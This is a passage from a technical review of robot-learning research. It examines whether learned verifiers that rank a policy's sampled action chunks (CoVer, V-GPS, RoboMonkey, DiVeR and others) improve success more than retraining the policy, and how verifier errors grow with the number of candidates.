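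A correlation of 0.15 from the real future is still low, which suggests that seeing the result of one chunk often isn't enough to judge it. On a task that involved turning on a stove, shifts of about 2 centimetres reliably changed the chance of success, but neither the real nor the imagined future up to 32 steps later showed which shifts were better. The difference appeared only later in the episode, as the policy continued from a slightly different position.

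A critic that ranks actions poorly can still help an agent that chooses many times. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), an agent tries each of four proposed actions for one step in a copy of its environment, and a learned critic values the real results. This raised the success rate from 54.4% with a single sampled action to 70.4%. Yet when the experimenters compared pairs of candidates from randomly chosen states, the critic put only 57% in the right order. Among the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps between the critic's two values, it put 71% in the right order. The true overall accuracy may be higher than 57%, because the experimenters estimated each candidate's chance of success from only three continuations.

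Results can also depend on which candidates a test includes. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) executed every candidate from saved starting states and compared a world model's scores with the measured results. Choosing by score beat random choice on one set of manipulation candidates but not on a set of scripted movements for pushing a T-shaped block. The two tests also measured success differently, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

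### Training a judge on executed candidates

Yuan and colleagues tested no judge that had learned from the outcomes of several candidates executed from one state. Such outcomes can be used to train a judge as well as test one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), for example, uses a search in simulation to try out a frozen policy's candidates, then trains an evaluator to predict the returns. On the robot, the evaluator chooses among new candidates without the simulator.

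Gao and colleagues trained a selector for Cosmos Policy on about 30,000 such runs from 320 starting states. The selector first predicts whether the policy's own chunk is likely to fail. If it isn't, the robot executes that chunk unchanged. Otherwise, a second predictor ranks 12 shifted versions and the robot executes the highest-ranked one. An earlier selector without the separate failure check learned to always keep the policy's chunk, because the shifted versions were worse on average.

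On new episodes of the training tasks in LIBERO-Plus, the selector raised success from 76.9% to 81.6%, a gain of 4.7 points (interval 1.9 to 7.6). Nearly all the improvement came from episodes where the robot started in an unusual position, in which success rose from 65.1% to 75.8%. When the objects were in unusual places, the policy already succeeded nearly 90% of the time and the selector did not help. A retrained selector raised success from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks absent from its training data.

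A control experiment shows that the ranking itself mattered. At single decisions, the full selector gained 2.0 points over the policy's own chunk. Keeping the same failure check but picking a random shift lost 1.9 points, and using the shift that had worked best in training gained only 0.1, so choosing well depended on the state.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to judge candidates when they differ in ways that matter and its training compares them directly. It is weaker evidence that judging is easier than generating, because the selector learned from thousands of outcomes that the policy had never seen, and the better candidates came from deliberate shifts rather than the policy's own samples. A model that picks one of 12 corrections based on the current state is also close to being a small policy. On the training tasks, a ranker that knew only the current state and the direction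 of each shift did nearly as well as one that also used the imagined future (1.9 points against 2.5 in cross-validation).

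## What happens as the number of candidates grows

If a verifier's scores are sound, the robot should do better as the number of candidates, N, rises, though each extra candidate adds less. A larger set is also more likely to include an action that a flawed verifier scores too highly. Testing one verifier at several values of N can therefore reveal faults that a success rate at a single N would not.

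### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Suppose each score is the candidate's true value plus an error, and both follow independent normal distributions with spreads σ and τ. If the winning score lies w above the average, then on average

- w × σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead is true value, and
- w × τ²/(σ² + τ²) is error.

If the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of σ = 1 and the verifier's errors have one of τ = 1.73, error makes up three quarters of the winner's lead over the average score. The highest-scoring of 4 candidates scores about 2.1 above average, of which 0.5 is true value and 1.5 is error. With 100 candidates, the lead is about 5.0, of which 1.25 is true value and 3.75 is error. The verifier overrates the winner more in the larger set, but the winner is also a better action, so sampling more still helps.

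Sampling more candidates stops helping when the verifier's largest errors fall on bad actions. A learned verifier is probably least accurate on actions unlike any in its training data, and larger candidate sets contain more of these. For example, the highest of 4 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1 standard deviation above the mean, while the highest of 64 is about 2.3 above it.

Suppose 1% of a policy's candidates are a strange movement that always fails but gets the top score. The other candidates each succeed half the time, and the verifier ranks those perfectly. The robot succeeds if the set contains no strange movement and at least one good one, which has probability 0.99^N × (1 − 0.5^N):

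| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50% | 90% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

At 64 candidates, the verifier provides little benefit, even though it would pick correctly about 98% of the time from pairs with one good and one bad candidate. High accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier will work on large sets.

A robot also chooses many times per task. With 16 candidates at each of 30 decisions, the verifier scores 480 actions in one episode, so even if it rarely overrates a bad action, the robot has many chances to choose one. The robot can recover from some of these choices.

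### The measured curves

The clearest sign of this problem in robotics comes from the offline test by Kwok and colleagues, in which verifiers chose among actions that OpenVLA sampled for recorded states. With V-GPS, action error began to rise beyond 8 candidates, while with RoboMonkey's verifier it kept falling up to 64. They conclude that choosing from larger sets exploits errors in V-GPS's value function, and that RoboMonkey's verifier, which is their own, is more robust to this.

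However, this test measures the same quantity that RoboMonkey's verifier learned to predict, so it can't show whether larger sets lead that verifier to choose actions that look typical but fail. V-GPS may also be finding movements that differ from the demonstrator's but work just as well. On a real arm, V-GPS improved Octo's success rate when choosing among 50 candidates, far more than the number at which its offline choices for OpenVLA began to worsen.

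Large sets also can't fully explain V-GPS's poor results with other policies. In simulated tests by Zhao and colleagues, V-GPS didn't help OpenVLA with only 8 candidates, the set size where V-GPS did best offline. With π0-FAST, the success rate was 57% without V-GPS and 53.5% with it. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign of a benefit.

The next table shows success rates in percent when the robot carries out whole tasks. A dash means the paper gives no number for that set size.

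| Selector | Policy and tasks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVeR | π0, LIBERO-Long | 83.5 | – | 84.0 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 89.3 | – |
| DiVeR | π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 93.5 | – | 94.8 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 | – |
| SVM | π0, LIBERO-Long | 83.5 | – | 82.8 | 85.2 | 85.5 | 86.5 | – |
| TACO | π0, LIBERO-Long | 83.5 | – | 84.2 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 85.0 | – |
| KDPE | π0, LIBERO-Long | 83.5 | – | 83.5 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 82.3 | – |
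| MG-Select | π0, LIBERO-Long | 83.5 | – | 82.0 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 86.3 | – |
| MG-Select | π0-FAST, RoboCasa | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 48.4 |
| VeriSpace | OpenVLA, SIMPLER | 37.0 | – | – | 55.0 | – | 56.0 | – |
| HDH | π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 78.8 | 82.3 | – | – | – | – | – |

DiVeR's curves come closest to what a reliable verifier should produce, because they rise with each increase in the number of candidates for both policies. With π0, the rise from 4 to 32 candidates is 5.3 points, with an interval of about 1.5 to 9 points if all three repetitions count as separate trials. DiVeR learned from the policy's own attempts, so few of that policy's candidates should differ much from its training data.

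A rising curve doesn't show that a selector judges outcomes, though. In the same tests, MG-Select gained 4.3 points between 4 and 32 candidates without learning from any outcomes. A larger N gives the version of MG-Select in *DiVeR* better scores as well as more choice, because it estimates the scores from the candidates and an equal number of samples with masked input. The same is true of KDPE, which estimates density from the candidates, but with π0 it got slightly worse between 8 and 32 candidates. This could be chance, or larger sets may have made KDPE follow the policy's most common mistakes more consistently.

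Jang and colleagues tested the widest range of candidate counts and describe the gains beyond four candidates as marginal. If scores and values were normally distributed, the 4.3-point gain at four candidates would grow to about 10 points at 64, but they measured a gain of only 4.6 points. Their scores may stop predicting success among the most confident candidates, or the candidates may be so alike that the larger sets contain few better actions. An oracle curve on the same candidates would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the success curves comes with one. The oracle would need several runs per candidate, because the chance that at least one candidate succeeds by luck also grows with N.

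VeriSpace gained 18 points with 8 candidates and only one more with 32. Under the same assumption of normality, it would have reached about 63% instead of 56%. But with 200 trials per set size, the margin of error for a difference is about 10 points, which is too wide to tell a plateau from steady improvement. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* tested its verifier, HDH, with only two candidates and leaves larger sets to future work.

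### How small the tested range is

Language-model researchers have tested much larger sets of candidates. When Cobbe and colleagues sampled more than their usual 100 solutions per maths problem, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then fell. They suggest that larger sets eventually include wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. If a robot verifier had a similar turning point, experiments with 32 or 64 candidates would not reach it.

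Kwok and colleagues' curve for 10,000 robot actions uses an oracle that knows the demonstrator's action. The oracle has no errors to exploit, so the curve doesn't fill this gap. Their learned verifier scores about 50 actions per second, so scoring 10,000 would take more than three minutes per decision.

Small improvements are also hard to detect. Suppose selecting among 16 candidates adds 4 points to a success rate near 50%. Under the normal model, increasing the number of candidates to 64 would add about 1.3 more points. Reducing the margin of error for that difference to 1.3 points would take roughly 11,000 trials with 16 candidates and another 11,000 with 64, far more than in any of these papers.

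### Defences against overrated actions

One defence against exploitation is to train the value function to give low values to unfamiliar actions, as V-GPS does. If the offline decline beyond 8 candidates does reflect exploitation, this training was not enough to prevent it. One possible reason is that the training penalised actions from a policy other than OpenVLA, so it may not have covered some of OpenVLA's unusual samples.

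V-GPS can also choose at random with probability proportional to exp(Q/β) instead of always taking the highest score. Suppose a fraction f of the policy's samples are overrated by an amount Δ and all other samples have equal scores. As N grows, the probability of executing an overrated action approaches

f × exp(Δ/β) / [f × exp(Δ/β) + 1 − f].

With f = 1% and Δ = 1, this is 2.7% for β = 1 and 99.6% for β = 0.1. Always taking the highest score would bring it to 100%. A large β limits the damage however many candidates the robot samples. But it weakens the effect of real differences of that size just as much, so the robot also loses some of the benefit of accurate scores.

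Averaging several verifiers reduces errors that they don't share. If each has an error with variance τ² and any two errors have correlation c, the average of k verifiers has an error variance of

τ² × [c + (1 − c)/k].

If the correlation c between the verifiers' errors is 0.5, averaging three verifiers reduces the variance by a third, and adding more can never reduce it by more than half. CoVer, a later verifier by Kwok and colleagues, averages three networks that differ only in their random starting points. In offline tests, its accuracy at matching actions to scenes and instructions kept improving as the number of networks rose to eight. Averaging therefore removes some noise, but networks trained on the same data may all give the same strange movement too high a score.

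CoVer also averages over actions. It rewords the instruction in eight ways, samples five actions for each wording and picks the wording whose five actions have the highest average score. It then executes the highest-scoring of those five. An action that the verifier overrates by 1 raises its wording's average by only 0.2, so it is less likely to determine which wording is picked. If its wording is picked, however, the robot may still execute that action, because the last step compares individual scores.

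The most common defence is to take candidates only from the policy and to keep N small. If the policy samples an action with probability p, best-of-N selection executes it with probability at most Np. With 16 candidates, an action that appears once in 10,000 samples is therefore chosen in at most 0.16% of decisions, however badly the verifier overrates it. Selectors such as KDPE and TACO go further by preferring actions typical of the policy or of earlier data, though this also excludes rare actions that would have worked.

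A correct Sudoku checker needs none of these precautions, because checking more random grids can only improve the chance of finding a solution. A robot's verifier that needs them gives dependable scores only near the actions that the policy already proposes. This weakens the claim that judging an arbitrary action is easy. But policies also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and ranking a good policy's own samples may still be easier than producing them.

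### Faster to compute or easier to get right

Time limits the number of candidates a real robot can consider. The table splits the time for one decision, in milliseconds, into sampling and scoring. The groups used different hardware, so the only fair comparisons are within a row or between DiVeR and RoboMeter.

| Verifier | Policy | Candidates | Sampling | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey | OpenVLA | 16, drawn from a curve fitted to 5 | About 300 | 350 |
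| CoVer | π0.5 | 16 | 445 | 8 |
| DiVeR | π0.5 | 16 | 205 | 1 |
| RoboMeter | π0.5 | 16 | 205 | 743 |
| HDH | π0.5 | 2 | 692, including simulation | 26 |

RoboMonkey takes about 650 milliseconds to generate and score 16 candidates, 41% less than if OpenVLA had generated all 16 itself. Drawing extra actions from a fitted distribution takes almost no time, so each additional candidate adds little beyond the time needed to score it.

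CoVer takes 453 milliseconds to sample and score 16 candidates and 873 milliseconds for 32, and nearly all of that time is spent on sampling. The 8 milliseconds counted for verification cover only the part of CoVer that processes the actions. The part that processes the image and instruction runs alongside the policy, so it adds no delay but still uses computing power. CoVer's robot experiments used 40 candidates per decision, which would take about 1.1 seconds if the time kept growing at the same rate.

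*DiVeR* reports that its verifier is over 700 times as fast as RoboMeter, the general vision-language model it outperformed, but this figure leaves out sampling. With sampling included, a decision takes about 206 milliseconds with DiVeR and 948 with RoboMeter, a 4.6-fold difference. DiVeR's verifier reuses the policy's features, so much of the work of judging is counted as sampling time.

Generation can also reuse computation across candidates. Jang and colleagues process the image and instruction once for all candidates instead of separately for each, which reduces the time for four candidates by 45%.

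Scoring an action can be quicker than generating one even when the two models are about the same size. RoboMonkey's verifier scores an action in 92 milliseconds, while OpenVLA takes 130 milliseconds to generate one, even with optimised software. The verifier is faster because it processes all seven numbers of an action at once, whereas OpenVLA must generate them one after another. An untrained verifier with the same design would be just as fast, so this advantage doesn't depend on how good the scores are.

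Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-6 Astra achieved a higher average success rate than HDH, although both were slower judges. GPT-5 took about 28 seconds per decision and GPT-6 Astra about 7, including network delays, compared with 0.7 seconds for HDH.

Complexity theorists call a solution easy to check when a fast procedure always gives the right verdict. RoboMonkey's verifier is fast, but it misjudges about one in six pairs of clearly different actions. Its speed shows that scoring actions takes less computing time than generating them, but it doesn't show that scoring them correctly is easier. A fair comparison of computing time would measure how long a policy takes to reach the same success rate with and without a verifier.

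## The same data spent on a verifier or on the policy

Most of the verifiers described so far learned from something the policy never received, such as depth maps, completion labels or records of failed attempts. A fairer experiment compares two uses of the same data, starting from the same policy. In one arm, researchers train the policy further on the data. In the other, they leave the policy unchanged, use the same amount of computation to train a verifier on the data, and have the verifier choose among the policy's samples. If judging actions is easier to learn than generating them, the verifier should raise the success rate more than further training does.

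This design comes closest to testing whether judging takes less data to learn. But it measures the gain from extra training, which depends on the policy's earlier training. If the policy was already trained on the same recordings, more training on them may add little, while a new model has yet to learn anything from them. A complete experiment therefore needs a third arm, in which researchers combine the first policy with a second one trained on those recordings.

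### How CoVer learns from demonstrations

Kwok and colleagues ran the two-arm comparison with CoVer, a verifier that scores how well an action chunk fits an image and an instruction. They wanted to fix a weakness of VLAs, which often fail when someone rewords a familiar instruction. For example, a policy told to put a Red Bull can on a plate often grasps a red Coca-Cola can, although the Red Bull can is blue.

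Demonstrations contain only actions that fit their instructions, so CoVer has to get its wrong examples from elsewhere. It gets them by mixing up the recordings. One part of the network turns an image and an instruction into a list of numbers, f. Another part turns the recent and upcoming actions into a list of the same length, a. The score s is the inner product of the two lists, which is high when they point in the same direction. Training takes 32,768 examples at a time, and the loss for example i is the average of

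−log[exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)] and −log[exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ)],

where sᵢⱼ is the score of image and instruction i with action j. The loss falls when the demonstrated action outscores the other actions in the batch, and when the right image and instruction outscore the others for that action. This is *contrastive training*. Each original instruction also comes with 16 synthetic rewordings, so that CoVer sees the same movement under many descriptions.

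For a large batch and a sufficiently flexible model, a standard result gives the ideal score as

s = log[p(a | f) / p(a)] + a constant,

where p(a | f) is how often demonstrators take the action in this situation and p(a) is how often they take it overall. Suppose demonstrators take one action 30% of the time both here and overall, and take another 10% of the time here but only 1% overall. The ideal verifier prefers the second action, because it is ten times as common here as elsewhere.

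An ideal imitation policy also has to learn p(a | f). That policy and the overall frequencies are enough to compute the ideal verifier's scores, so the rule CoVer tries to learn is hardly simpler than the policy's. CoVer could still be easier to train to a useful level, because it only has to separate the candidates it receives.

In a test that mixed demonstrated actions with randomly chosen ones, CoVer reached 76.5% precision and 78% recall. With equal numbers of both, that means it misjudges nearly one action in four. Even so, using it to choose among 16 of the policy's samples reduced action error by 11% on recordings it hadn't trained on.

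### Forty candidates from eight wordings

On the robot, a general vision-language model writes CoVer's eight rewordings of the user's instruction once, after seeing the first camera image. At every decision, CoVer picks one wording and then one of the five action chunks the policy sampled for that wording.

The verifier scores every action chunk against the user's own instruction, so chunks generated from a rewording that changes the meaning should score lower. This matters because the rewordings contain mistakes. When the user wants a zucchini put on a towel, three of the eight mention a plate instead.

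Kwok and colleagues compared the policy π0, which had already been trained on Bridge V2, with a version trained on the same recordings with reworded instructions. They tested four familiar tasks in SIMPLER and three with new objects and distractors, all with deliberately awkward instructions such as "Balance the carrot on the ceramic platter." The table gives average success in percent.

| System | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
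|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 41.5 | 29.7 |
| Base policy with one random rewording | 42.3 | 28.7 |
| Base policy with RoboMonkey's verifier | 7.5 | 24.7 |
| Retrained policy | 44.0 | 48.7 |
| Base policy with CoVer | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Retrained policy with CoVer | 65.5 | 62.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, verification gains 22 and 13 points over training the policy on the same data. Those figures match the last row, which combines CoVer with the retrained policy. CoVer with the base policy beats the retrained policy by 13.0 points on familiar tasks and 12.3 on unfamiliar ones. The main text gives these gains as 15 and 12, so its first figure is slightly too high.

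The advantage also varies between tasks. CoVer with the base policy beat the retrained policy by 27 points at stacking blocks and by 16 to 22 points on the tasks with the eggplant, the Red Bull can and the tennis ball. On the other three tasks, the difference was between −1 and 4 points.

On unfamiliar tasks, retraining raised the base policy's success rate by 19 points without CoVer but by only one point with it, probably because the two methods fix many of the same misunderstandings. On familiar tasks, retraining added 2.5 points without CoVer and 8.5 with it, so the two methods complement each other.

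The value of spending data on a verifier depends heavily on the verifier's design. RoboMonkey's 7-billion-parameter verifier learned from Bridge V2 too, yet it reduced π0's success on familiar tasks from 41.5% to 7.5%. Kwok and colleagues, some of whom built RoboMonkey, attribute the drop to the verifier having learned from OpenVLA's actions, which differ from π0's, and to its scoring of single steps, which breaks up π0's action chunks.

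### Tests on a real arm and with a stronger policy

On a real WidowX arm, CoVer with the base policy beat the retrained policy by 30 points on one task and 60 on another. In both tasks, the robot had to recognise the right object among distractors. One object was a Red Bull can and the other was a bottle of Pepto-Bismol, which isn't in Bridge V2. The base policy alone never succeeded, and often the arm didn't move.

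CoVer also helped π0.5, a stronger policy, on three simulated tasks from a benchmark called PolaRiS. Average task progress rose from 40.0% to 53.9%, and full success from 3.8% to 13.1%. About four fifths of the gain in success came from scrubbing a frying pan, where the rate rose from 10.7% to 33.3%. The success rate for stacking blocks stayed near zero. Each single-task rate comes from 150 episodes. The test only compared π0.5 with and without CoVer, so it doesn't show how much π0.5 would have improved if it had been trained on the same data.

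### What else CoVer had

Kwok and colleagues estimate that training CoVer took 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, about a quarter of the 5.4 × 10²⁰ used to retrain the policy. This makes CoVer's lead more impressive, but most of the saving comes from keeping its image and text encoders frozen during training. For each example, adjusting the rest of the network takes about 1 billion operations, compared with 330 billion for processing the example. The estimate leaves out the computation originally used to train the encoders.

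Those encoders may also explain much of the success. They come from SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text from the web, and that training is a more likely source of knowledge about Pepto-Bismol than robot recordings of other objects. According to the paper, training a VLA on robot data makes it lose some of its knowledge about images and language, and freezing the encoders preserves that knowledge. If so, the gain may come from the frozen encoders, which a policy could also use. A fair control would train an action generator on the same frozen features.

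An experiment on CoVer's size supports the same conclusion. The versions with 250 and 500 million parameters have image encoders of the same size, but the larger version's text encoder is seven times as big. The larger version matched actions to instructions more accurately, which Kwok and colleagues attribute mainly to its better understanding of language.

The final system also averages three copies of the verifier, uses a vision-language model to reword the instruction, and draws 40 samples per decision. The retrained policy gets one sample and the user's awkward wording. It might have done much better with the same rewordings, or with a vote among 40 samples. The verifier takes less compute to train, but that saving happens once, while the extra sampling uses more compute at every decision.

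### What random choice would score

The experiment has no result for picking one of the same 40 candidates at random. Its "random rewording" control used one wording per task, fixed for the whole episode, so its result depends on which wording was drawn.

In the Red Bull task, five of the eight rewordings call the can blue, which tells the policy which can to grasp. With the control's wording, "Put the energy drink on the large plate", the robot succeeded in 1% of trials. If it succeeded half the time with wordings that mention the colour and 1% of the time with the others, picking one of the eight at random for each episode would succeed about 32% of the time without any verifier, slightly more often than the retrained policy (29%).

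Random choice among the 40 candidates would also switch wordings during an episode. This could help by limiting a bad wording to some of the movements, or it could make the robot reach for one can and then the other. Because the result is hard to predict, we can't tell how much of CoVer's gain comes from judging actions and how much from clearer instructions. The rewordings do improve the set of candidates. An oracle that chose the action closest to the demonstrator's found closer ones among samples from several wordings than among equally many samples from one.

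CoVer must still contribute something on at least some tasks. The robot stacked the blocks 51% of the time with CoVer, 17% with the user's own wording, and 1% with the control's wording. But if one of the other wordings works very well on its own, finding it once for each task would achieve much the same result without judging individual movements.

### V-GPS compared with further training

Nakamoto and colleagues also compared their value function with further training of a policy. Training Octo-small further on Bridge V2 reduced its average success on the four WidowX tasks in SIMPLER from 30% to 22%, while adding the value function raised it to 38%.

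They conclude that reranking actions is better than training the policy further. But they point out that Octo had already learned from Bridge V2, so the extra training gave it no new recordings. That training also lowered success, so it is weak evidence of how much a policy could learn from the data. The value function also learned from a second robot's recordings and from labels marking when each task was complete, and the extra training used neither.

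Another of the paper's baselines, a Diffusion Policy trained only on Bridge V2, is closer in design to the value function and uses the same kind of image encoder, a ResNet-34. It averaged 12% on the four tasks, but it worked alone, while the value function chose among Octo's proposals, so the low average doesn't show that the data did more good in a verifier. On the eggplant task, the Diffusion Policy alone succeeded 37% of the time, whereas the value function never succeeded when it chose among random actions. A fairer test would combine the Diffusion Policy's proposals with Octo's.

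Nakamoto and colleagues also trained the IQL version of the value function on all, half and a tenth of Bridge V2. Octo-small's success rate on the eggplant task was 49% alone and 59%, 59% and 55% with these three value functions, respectively. If each rate comes from 300 trials, as in their other tests with Octo, the interval for the gain with a tenth of the data runs from about −2 to 14 points, which is too wide to show that a judge needs little data. They also report no results for policies trained on the same fractions.

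### Training a policy on a value function's scores

Reinforcement learning from fixed datasets offers a more controlled comparison, because researchers can take one value function and use it either to select actions or to train the policy. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* did this in eight simulated environments, with 15,488 training runs. It compared three uses of the same value function Q:

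- *Selection* is best-of-N selection among an imitator's samples.
- *Weighted imitation* trains a policy to copy the dataset's actions, giving each a weight of exp(α[Q(s, a) − V(s)]), where V(s) is the estimated value of the state and α sets how strongly good actions count.
- *Value-gradient training* changes the policy so that Q rises for the action it produces, with a second term that keeps it close to the dataset.

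Value-gradient training matched or beat selection in 15 of 16 combinations of environment and value function, often by a wide margin. On one walking task, for example, it scored 191 to selection's 140. Selection beat weighted imitation in 9 of the 16. Training can therefore usually build the information in a value function into the policy, but weighted imitation is a poor way to do it. It can only blend actions in the dataset, while following the value gradient lets a policy move beyond them.

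The same experiments separately varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy, which comes close to testing where extra data should go. In a maze task with a four-legged robot, more policy data helped most under weighted imitation, whatever the value of α. More value data helped most under value-gradient training with only a weak pull towards the dataset. So the best use of extra data depended on the training method, even with the same task and value function design.

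These results show that a judge can be useful in training even if it isn't used at run time. They don't show that the policy could have learned the same behaviour without a judge, because it learned from the value function's scores. Learning to judge first may still have been the easier route.

The study suggests that selection at run time also helps because the value function can guide the policy in states that weren't in the training data. After training on fixed data, the policies practised in the simulator. In many environments, their errors fell on the states they visited but hardly changed on the recorded states. This suggests that they had already learned the recorded states about as well as they could and were failing in new ones. The value function can also be used at run time to adjust the policy's action in the direction that raises Q, which did better than selection in many tasks.

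### Later comparisons that favour selection

Some later work favors selection more strongly. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested small control networks on 30 simulated tasks, including moving blocks and walking through mazes. For each environment, all models learned from the same fixed dataset. An imitator alone succeeded about 14% of the time. A policy trained with an IQL value function reached 47.9%, and the imitator reached 68.5% when an IQL value function chose among its samples.

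This seems to contradict the earlier result, perhaps because IQL normally trains its policy by weighted imitation, the method that did worst there. Lin and colleagues also tested TRL, a different way of learning values, with a policy that follows the value gradient. Averaging their results over the six environments gives 51% for that policy and 57% for selection with the same kind of value function. The gap shrinks from 21 points to 6, and about half of the remaining gap comes from a single environment.

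Their block-moving experiment has the control that CoVer's lacks. The imitator succeeded 7.2% of the time with one sample and 6.7% when it picked one of 32 at random, but 77% when the value function chose among four, so the gain clearly came from the value function's scores. Success fell to 62% when the value function chose among 32. V-GPS shows a similar decline with its IQL value function, which raised Octo-small's success on the eggplant task to 59% with 10 candidates but lowered it to 35% with 100.

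*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani et al., 2025) studied robots that learn from their own attempts. In each of 10 to 20 rounds, the robot made 200 attempts at a simulated manipulation task and then trained on everything it had collected. Imitating all attempts worked worst. Imitating only the successful ones helped at first but soon levelled off. The best method trained a value function on the attempts and used it to choose among the policy's samples. This method usually improved further when the robot made more attempts per round.

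This is better evidence for using a robot's experience to train a verifier, but the comparison was uneven. The value function learned from failures, which imitation of successes discards. Each method also collected its own attempts, so their data differed after the first round. Dong and colleagues also found that selection beat using the value function to train the policy, but they too trained the policy by weighted imitation.

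Other work avoids the comparison because training a diffusion model, or a related *flow* model, on a value function takes a lot of computation. The value function's gradient has to pass back through every step the model uses to generate an action. *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses selection partly for this reason, and leaves combining selection with value gradients to future work. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy purely by imitation and uses the value function's gradient only while the policy generates an action. Selection can therefore be more practical even where a policy could, in principle, learn the same behaviour.

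### The distillation test

A more direct way to test whether a policy could match its verifier's choices is to train the policy on those choices. Researchers would run the policy with the verifier, record each state and the chosen action, and train a copy of the policy to imitate the recorded choices. They would then run the copy without the verifier, with one sample per decision. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another system's behaviour.

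The copy only has to shift probability among actions that the policy already produces. If an action scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's samples, best-of-N selection makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely. With 16 candidates, an action better than 99% of samples becomes about 14 times as likely, and an average one is almost never selected. The copy must learn to tell from the image which actions the verifier would score highly, so it has to learn what the verifier has learned about the scene.

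If the copy does as well as the policy with the verifier, the policy could already represent the better behaviour, but its original training didn't produce it. That would be evidence against the idea that a verifier can represent something a policy can't. Learning to judge first could still be the easier way to learn the better behaviour, as it was for summaries in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

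If the copy does worse, its network may be too small, the training method may lose information, or the copy may fail in states that the recordings don't cover. *QPILOTS* (2026), for example, notes that compressing a many-step flow policy into a one-step policy gives up part of the original's expressive power. The copy should therefore have the same architecture as the original. It also needs a control, such as a second copy trained on candidates picked at random in the same states, because further training alone can change a policy.

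Lin and colleagues ran something close to this test in a puzzle environment, although their policy learned from the value function's scores rather than its choices. The policy succeeded 32% of the time alone and 72% when a value function chose among four of its samples, so it had evidently learned only part of what the value function could contribute. If it was trained by weighted imitation, as IQL policies normally are, the shortfall may come more from the training method than from the policy.

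Nakamoto and colleagues tried the policies trained alongside their two value functions, and neither succeeded once on the two tasks they report. Both policies kept the gripper open throughout. Their outputs followed a single bell curve, which is a very poor fit for a gripper that is either open or closed. The failure therefore shows that this kind of policy was unsuitable, but we can't tell from it whether Octo could have learned the value function's preferences.

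CoVer would be a good candidate for the distillation test on VLAs, and Kwok and colleagues suggest using it to train policies further in future work. If π0 learned to imitate CoVer's choices given the user's original wording, it might keep much of the benefit without drawing 40 samples per decision.

### Controls for a direct test

A direct test would have to combine several controls that now appear in separate studies.

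| Control | What a direct test would do | Where it exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Train verifier and policy on the same recordings and labels, including any failures | Lin and colleagues; roughly in CoVer, apart from the rewordings at run time |
| Pretraining | Start both from the same pretrained model and freeze the same parts | Small control networks that learn from scratch, as in Lin and colleagues; not in CoVer or V-GPS |
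| Size | Compare the verifier with a second policy of equal size | V-GPS comes close in size to Octo-small, but adds a second model to it |
| Computation at run time | Give both systems the same number of samples or the same time | One environment in Lin and colleagues, where both policies choose among equally many samples |
| Random choice | Pick at random from the same candidates | One task for V-GPS, one environment in Lin and colleagues, and the tests of DiVeR on RoboCasa and of HDH |
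| Executed outcomes | Run every candidate several times from the same state | Gao and colleagues, and Liu, Sun and colleagues, but without a policy trained on the same data |
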